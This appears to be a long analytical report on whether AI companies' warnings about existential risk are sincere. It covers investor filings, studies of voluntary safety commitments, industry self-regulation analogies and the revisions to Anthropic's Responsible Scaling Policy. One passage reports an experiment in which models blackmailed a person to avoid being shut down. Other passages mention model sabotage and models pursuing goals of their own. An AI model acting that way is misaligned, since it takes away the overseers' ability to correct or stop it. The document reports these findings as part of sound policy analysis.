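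In *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues worry that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that are already happening. They introduce the point with a Buddhist story in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare concludes that the world is ending and starts a stampede. They argue that people who profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate on its ethics. A financial interest can bias even honest people's judgement without their noticing, and wealthy people in rich countries may overlook the problems that AI causes elsewhere.

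They want a "wide-angle lens" that takes seriously the possibility that AI could cause extinction, alongside fairness, the harms of current systems, and other threats to humanity such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

They don't measure how much attention talk of extinction takes from other subjects, though, and the best-known experiments on this found no such effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to about 10,800 people in total. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but legislators and company safety teams may respond differently because their time is limited.

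Khlaaf says that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on problems such as ordinary chatbot errors. If a company's safety staff spend all their time on biological weapons, nobody may be left to work on fraud. That would be harmful even if the staff were right to worry about the weapons.

### Critics who think the danger is real

Jones, Seymour and Khlaaf think AI companies talk too much about catastrophe, while other critics accuse the same companies of not taking it seriously enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not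 all that high".

These two groups want nearly opposite things. A critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy would like executives to stop talking about it, while Soares wants them to state the risk plainly and do everything they can to change the situation. Both may still distrust the same company, and many people in the two groups signed the same statement in November 2026.

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety image to attract investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for laws that serve its interests.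 They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers are the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the economist Oliver Hart, who argued, together with Luigi Zingales, that shareholders care about more than money. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree on anything about AI.

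They could agree on this partly because the statement doesn't mention extinction. Someone who dismisses that danger can still object to a company that gathers power in the name of safety. The list therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Some signers, including the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, have interests of their own.

Anthropic generally answers the charge of racing with the participation argument, but this doesn't address the charge about lobbying. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of trying to weaken safety bills. Such an effort would be hard to justify as a way of making rivals more careful.

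### What Anthropic tells investors

American companies must tell investors what could go wrong before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Much of the section concerns ordinary business problems, such as losing staff or running short of computing power.

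In the key sentence of its SEC filing, Anthropic says that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. They are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it, copy it, turn it into a weapon or let it act largely on its own. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the full sentence.

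Mills calls the filing unusually candid and says Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a filing. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes the danger is real, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

The wording supports him, because Anthropic tells investors that people have concerns, including some at the company, without saying that the company shares them or giving a probability. Amodei has publicly given a probability of 10 to 25 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites that estimate as an example of how openly the company has discussed the risks, and finds the filing's warnings unsurprising for that reason. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had written that "we really do earnestly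 believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI, an online publication.

So Anthropic's leaders have given the public a starker warning than the company gave its investors. This counts against the simplest version of the charge that extinction talk is advertising. If it were meant to impress investors, the company would have had good reason to put it prominently in the document written for them.

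Lawyers also shape these documents, so the documents are poor evidence of what directors believe. Shareholders may sue a company for leaving out a risk, but rarely for listing too many, so a cautious lawyer would include extinction even if the directors thought it far-fetched. The same lawyer would also avoid vivid language. Anthropic warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

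Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out a more basic limit, which is that Anthropic counts harms only as they might become costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. Securities law doesn't require such a statement.

Larger technology companies have described AI risk to investors much more narrowly. In 2018 Microsoft warned that flawed algorithms and biased data could bring legal liability and damage its reputation. Alphabet's annual report for that year contained a similar warning about ethical and legal problems. Meta's report for 2024 listed the risks of bias, defamation and intellectual property infringement. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so Anthropic is not the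 only firm where public warnings have been starker than those given to investors.

### Costly signals

A company can profit from sounding worried about existential risk, so its words alone are weak evidence that it is worried. Economists look instead for a costly signal, an act that is worthwhile only for someone who holds the belief.

Let C be what a safety measure costs a company, and R what the company earns from looking careful, through recruits, customers and goodwill. A purely commercial company takes the measure if R is greater than C. A sincere company also places some value B on reducing the danger, so it takes the measure if R + B is greater than C. The measure separates the two companies only when

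$$R < C < R + B.$$

Suppose looking careful is worth $2 billion, and the sincere company would pay another $6 billion for safety itself:

| Measure | Cost | Commercial company | Sincere company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a risk report | $50 million | Does it | Does it |
| Delay a valuable model | $5 billion | Refuses | Does it |
| Stop development for two years | $50 billion | Refuses | Refuses |

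The risk report is therefore not evidence for or against sincerity. Refusing to stop for two years doesn't prove insincerity either, but it does imply that B is at most $48 billion. Someone who valued every life at $1 million would pay that much to remove a 1 in 170,000 risk of extinction. A company that refuses must value other people's lives at far less, or think stopping would remove almost no risk because its rivals would carry on.

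Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or commercial. If all sincere companies and nine in ten commercial ones would issue warnings, hearing a warning should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If six in ten sincere companies but only one in ten commercial ones would delay a valuable model, seeing a delay should raise that estimate from 50 percent to 86 percent.

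But outsiders can't observe R, and publicity increases it, so a sacrifice that wins admiring headlines may pay for itself. The most convincing acts are therefore expensive ones that the company doesn't advertise. Acts that reduce other dangers are also weaker evidence that a company believes in extinction risk. Anthropic lost federal business in 2026 after refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but a company could do that without believing that AI might kill everyone.

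For the same reason, warnings are more convincing if they were made before there was anything to sell. Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. This shows that they didn't invent the fear as marketing, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the cynical explanations are all false, because a company can still use a sincere fear to sell things.

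### Mixed motives

Anthropic's researchers staged a situation in which a model could resist being shut down by blackmailing someone, and some models did so. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the team explaining that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", and to make it visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the danger.

The experiment could serve both as publicity and as a warning. A cynic could call it a publicity stunt, but a researcher who sincerely believed that politicians were ignoring a deadly risk would also look for a vivid demonstration. The researcher might not know which purpose mattered more to their employer.

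A selfish motive does not make a warning false. An arms manufacturer may boast about how many people its missiles can kill in order to sell them, and the boast can still be true. Self-interest is a reason to give a speaker's testimony less weight, but not to assume that the opposite is true. An AI company could even have reasons to understate the danger, since admitting it invites lawsuits and regulation.

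People with less to gain from talk of existential risk are more credible sources on it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. They could all be wrong, since expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. But their answers are hard to reconcile with Philip Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that extinction is a story the AI industry itself has imposed.

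## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Keeping a promise can cost money, so a company's record on its promises is better evidence of what it cares about than its warnings are. Researchers have had time to check two sets of promises that the leading AI companies made to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies have mostly kept the promises that were cheap to keep or good for business. Their record is much worse on the promises that bear on existential risk, though they may have kept some of these without saying so publicly.

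### What they promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated images, and using AI to fight cancer and climate change. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they did.

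The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and South Korean governments announced them, and the UK called the agreement a world first because the 16 signers included companies from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

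The halting clause is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. The signers also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly, and the clause is one of those approaches. So a company could abandon the clause, publish its reasons and still claim to have kept the agreement.

### The White House commitments

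*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of those commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately searched for evidence that it met each indicator, using only documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

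The average company scored 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
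| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score is inflated because a company that makes no audio or images automatically gets all four labelling points, as Anthropic did. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 percent.

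Some of the remaining points are for things the companies would have done anyway. All 16 describe their models' capabilities, for example, which they also do in their marketing. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Only those two had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information. Only five of the 16 published the results of tests for severe dangers.

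Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none of the companies that train frontier models got full marks. (Some of the study's tables show ten zeros and an average of 23 percent, because they give Palantir full credit on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models.) Weak security is one of the more worrying gaps, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

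The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69 percent) than the eight that signed in September (45 percent). Both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies.

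These two results compare nearly the same groups, because all six members of the forum are among the seven July signers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. So being a large frontier developer probably matters more than signing early. Forum membership can itself earn a company two points, but that accounts for only about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

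### How a company earns a point

One of the three indicators on model weights comes from a promise to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. A company gets the point if its documents show that it runs such a programme for its own models or AI services.

Anthropic received the point because its scaling policy mentions an insider risk programme, while OpenAI did not because the researchers found no evidence that it had one. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to other businesses, but it did not receive the point either because it had published nothing that clearly showed it used the service to protect its own AI.

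The other two indicators cover storing the weights securely and limiting access to staff who need them. Anthropic earned the point for secure storage but not the one for limited access, because its policy discusses access controls in general without saying that they restrict who can reach the weights. It scored two points out of three, or 67 percent.

No one inspected the companies to assign these scores. Anthropic earned a point for a line in a policy document, and OpenAI may watch for insiders despite its zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that security teams have good reasons not to describe their methods to potential thieves. But they argue that at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping anyone steal a model.

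A company can also earn a point for one action while another of its actions works against the same goal. Meta gets credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers decided to reward any constructive step because promises such as "protecting children" are too vague to determine when a company has kept them.

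The study therefore can't show how many promises the companies kept, but it does show that about half the time the public had no way of knowing. That is a serious failing, because one stated purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and suggest requiring each company to report on its progress after six months.

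### The Seoul frameworks

It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from ten of the 16 original Seoul signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have published no safety framework.

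Of the four companies that signed later, Nvidia and the American start-up Magic have published frameworks, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI haven't. So none of the three Chinese signers has published the framework it promised.

Fewer companies were on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked the original 16 just after the deadline of February 10, 2025, and found that only six had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. More may have published a framework by the deadline but left out something they had promised. The ten that fell short included Meta and xAI, which both have frameworks now. The Midas Project gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

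A company can also publish a framework without its most important part, the conditions for halting deployment and development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared 12 published frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The Seoul clause requires both, and only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

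The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that the first four of those companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. The best-known case is Anthropic, which rewrote its pledge in February 2026. The Seoul clause makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, but some of the new versions do. Because the signers allowed their approaches to evolve, these companies may not have broken the letter of the agreement, but a promise to stop is worth little if a company can rewrite it when stopping looks expensive.

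### How outside graders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad comparison of AI companies' safety practices. It covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence that the institute collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade |
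| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of a company's overall grade. Alibaba Cloud never signed, but it scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in its previous edition, four received lower grades, three stayed the same and only Meta improved.

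OpenAI received 83 percent from Wang and colleagues but a C from the panel, mostly because the two applied different standards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had documented a step at all, while the panel asked whether its efforts were good enough given the danger.

The reviewers' two main complaints were that few of the frameworks' thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards, and that it is often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, Google DeepMind hasn't said which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. xAI's framework doesn't name any decision-making authority.

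The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, but Anthropic's listing is based on the company's own survey response. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had published frameworks but were still putting them into practice more than a year after the Seoul deadline. None of the nine companies had run a trial on its flagship model to measure how much access to it helps people do serious harm.

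The Chinese companies score badly partly because the index gives credit for voluntary documents. Chinese developers work under binding national rules, so they have less reason to write their own policies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules to make the comparison fairer, but reviewers still objected that leaving everything to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about existential risk. That objection is reasonable for Z.ai, which promised a framework and whose chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but less fair to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which promised no framework.

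The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its panel includes prominent advocates of stronger safety measures, so a company could fairly call the examiners strict. The examiners also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. I would trust the facts behind the grades more than the grades themselves.

 The missing frameworks and the weakened pledges are matters of record, whatever grade anyone gives them.

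Other assessments from 2026 are also critical. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices, and rated the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though these ratings are one analyst's. Rost included the commitments because in practice they governed the most capable systems, which is less true now that the European Commission can enforce its rules.

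### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

None of this research shows whether making a promise changes what a company does. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that signed a commitment with similar companies that didn't, before and after the signing. The AI industry is too young and has too few companies for a good comparison of this kind, but researchers have made one in the chemical industry.

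American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. Members of the main trade association agreed to follow codes of conduct on pollution, plant safety and other subjects, but the association had no real means of punishing those that didn't.

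*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked by checking whether members' plants were cleaning up faster than other companies' plants. It used the US government's records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which cover the years before and after the programme began. For each plant, it compared actual emissions with an estimate based on the plant's size and type of production. Lenox described a sample of 1,500 companies in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle.

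Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their findings give no support to the hope that a shared code and peer pressure would be enough. The study doesn't prove that joining made companies dirtier, since the companies that joined differed from the rest in other ways, and emissions reflect only part of what the programme covered.

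Lenox gives three reasons why such programmes fail, and all of them could apply to AI. The first is adverse selection, where companies with poor records join because they have the most to gain from a better reputation. The second is moral hazard, where a company that has joined can stop making an effort if nobody is checking. The third is free-riding, where companies can benefit from the industry's better public image without doing anything to earn it. Mistral, for example, is still listed as a Seoul signer but has not yet published a framework.

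### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies had more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

The institute sends teams of inspectors, including engineers from other power companies, to each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

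The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania ignored years of criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left.

Across the industry, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000. The institute was only partly responsible, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and plants make more money when they run without interruption. But most historians of the industry regard the institute as a success.

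Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. That gave the best operators a reason to put pressure on the worst. Most of the companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help each other without helping a competitor. The inspectors examined plants rather than published policies, and they had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

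AI companies have few of these advantages. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and a leading company might gain from a rival's accident rather than suffer for it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the forum hasn't disclosed which companies have shared anything or what kinds of incident were involved. No industry body inspects the companies' laboratories, and the outside audits that Illinois will require don't start until 2028.

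The nuclear companies also got their warning from an accident they could survive. Three Mile Island ruined a reactor but caused no detectable deaths, and it frightened the whole industry into accepting inspections. AI companies would have to accept similar inspections before their own worst accident.

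## Can one company hold back while its rivals go on?

American nuclear operators rarely competed for the same customers, so one that took extra care was unlikely to lose business to another. But an AI company that delays a model to make it safer may lose the market to a rival that doesn't wait. Game theorists study this kind of problem with a table of payoffs.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to hold back until their safeguards are ready or to go on without them. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell:

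| | B holds back | B goes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going on and 3 by holding back. If B goes on, A gets 1 by going on and 0 by holding back. So A does better by going on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go on and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each firm still gains by breaking it.

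Now change the 4 to a 2. A regulator might fine a firm that went on alone, or its leaders might realise that winning the race with an unsafe model could kill them too. A firm that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back as well, since 3 is more than 2. But a firm that expects its rival to go on will still go on, since 1 is more than 0. Either outcome can last, and trust decides which one the firms get. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 3p from holding back and

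$$2p + 1(1 - p) = 1 + p$$

from going on. A holds back if p is above one half.

A needs more trust in each rival as the number of rivals grows. If restraint is better for A only when every rival also holds back, A has to be more than 50 percent sure that they all will. With five rivals that decide independently, A has to be about 87 percent sure of each.

B's leaders may also prefer a race to a joint pause if they think the danger is imaginary. In that case, no promise from A will change what they do, though a law might. People often disagree about what a careful company should do because they disagree about which of these situations it is in.

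### The pledge Anthropic made in 2023

The best-known attempt by one company to bind itself is Anthropic's pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards weren't ready, which it made in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic later called the policy a public promise not to build or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

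From its first version in 2023, the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, when Anthropic's own AI could help stop it. This exception would almost never apply to an ordinary competitor.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the company's commitments conditional in principle, although Anthropic put the condition in a footnote.

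The company first had to meet a demanding level of its own policy in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also amended the standard's security requirements. The safeguards already did not have to stop model theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended this exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just as it has to meet it.

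The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that being confident of this was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do in such cases. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

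### What replaced the pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low. The company attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

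The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep its current filters, access controls and security at least as strong | Make a strong case that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
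| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it, making a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong case that the model won't do this |
| Double the speed of AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have outsiders review its risk reports | Make a strong case that even top states and company insiders can't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model won't cause one by itself |

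Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendations for the first two kinds of model. It promises less for a model that doubles the speed of AI progress, the kind it considers most dangerous, and writes that it can't guarantee safety by itself.

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk, and explain why it thinks their benefits justify the danger. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because rivals have similar ones.

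Normally the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the company goes ahead largely because of marginal risk, arguing that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable anyway, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must then both approve. The company can still argue that someone else would do it anyway, but these requirements make that argument harder to use casually.

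Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong case | It will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
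| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay |

For now, "highly capable" means able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That pace sounds close to the threshold, so the two promises to delay may matter soon.

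Under the promise about having a lead, the lead is time that Anthropic can use for safety work. A company that is four months ahead can wait four months before a rival catches up. The promise to match careful competitors works like the version of the game with a 2 in it, because Anthropic gives up the chance to exploit a rival's restraint. Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has close competitors and even one of them is careless, which is the most likely situation when several companies are near the frontier.

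Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026, and none restored the pledge. In version 3.1 the company made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom has some value, since a rigid policy could have made pausing harder, but every company already has it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

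### Why the person who led the rewrite wanted it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea for such policies. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has an interest in the company's success. But his reasons are specific enough to judge on their merits.

Karnofsky argues that the pledge distorted the company's assessment of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop development for years, at enormous cost and, he thinks, with little benefit to the public. Everyone involved knew this, and he felt great pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The announcement about Opus 4.6 came when this pressure would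 have been strong.

This problem is real, but it arises with any rule that has consequences. A restaurant owner has a reason to hide rats from a health inspector who can close the kitchen. The usual solution is to make the inspector independent and keep closing dirty kitchens. Anthropic has moved some way towards this by providing for outside review in version 3.0, but it required a review only when a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that a safety researcher would need.

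Karnofsky's other main reason is the grey zone in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. The original plan assumed that this zone would be narrow. A company would test its model, find a clear danger, and use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act.

Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the biology tests that researchers can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

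A company that paused in the grey zone would have to tell the public that it had stopped because it couldn't rule out a disaster. Karnofsky expects most people would see this as crying wolf. He thinks a pause to sound the alarm might be right in some future situation, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

He also thinks that the requirements of the higher safety levels were impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Karnofsky found that staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, which was difficult but achievable, and much less urgently towards levels that seemed out of reach. He prefers a public Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that are ambitious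 but possible. By April Anthropic had achieved two of these goals. It had launched a set of ambitious security projects and completed an internal report about its data retention policies. We can't infer much from either about how the company would behave when a goal became expensive.

### Is the race a coordination problem?

Anthropic and Karnofsky explain differently why a pause by one company would fail. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, which implies that the developers would all be better off if they slowed down together. Karnofsky instead thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

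Both accounts support dropping an unconditional pledge, but they imply different replacements. If rivals would join a pause that they trusted, Anthropic should offer to stop when they do, and spend heavily on ways for everyone to check that the others have stopped. If some rivals want to race regardless, the offer won't affect them, and Anthropic should put its effort into laws that bind them.

Karnofsky's account may be right about some companies and wrong about others. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would support a pause if everyone else joined. A third company that refused could still keep theirs from pausing, and then even firms that trust each other completely would need a government to make it join.

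Williams and Freund similarly conclude from Anthropic's own argument that if one company can't solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. In March, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its reasoning implied it should. The company later asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, which partly answers their criticism.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

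Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and with explaining its decisions about internal models in a way that no other frontier company does.

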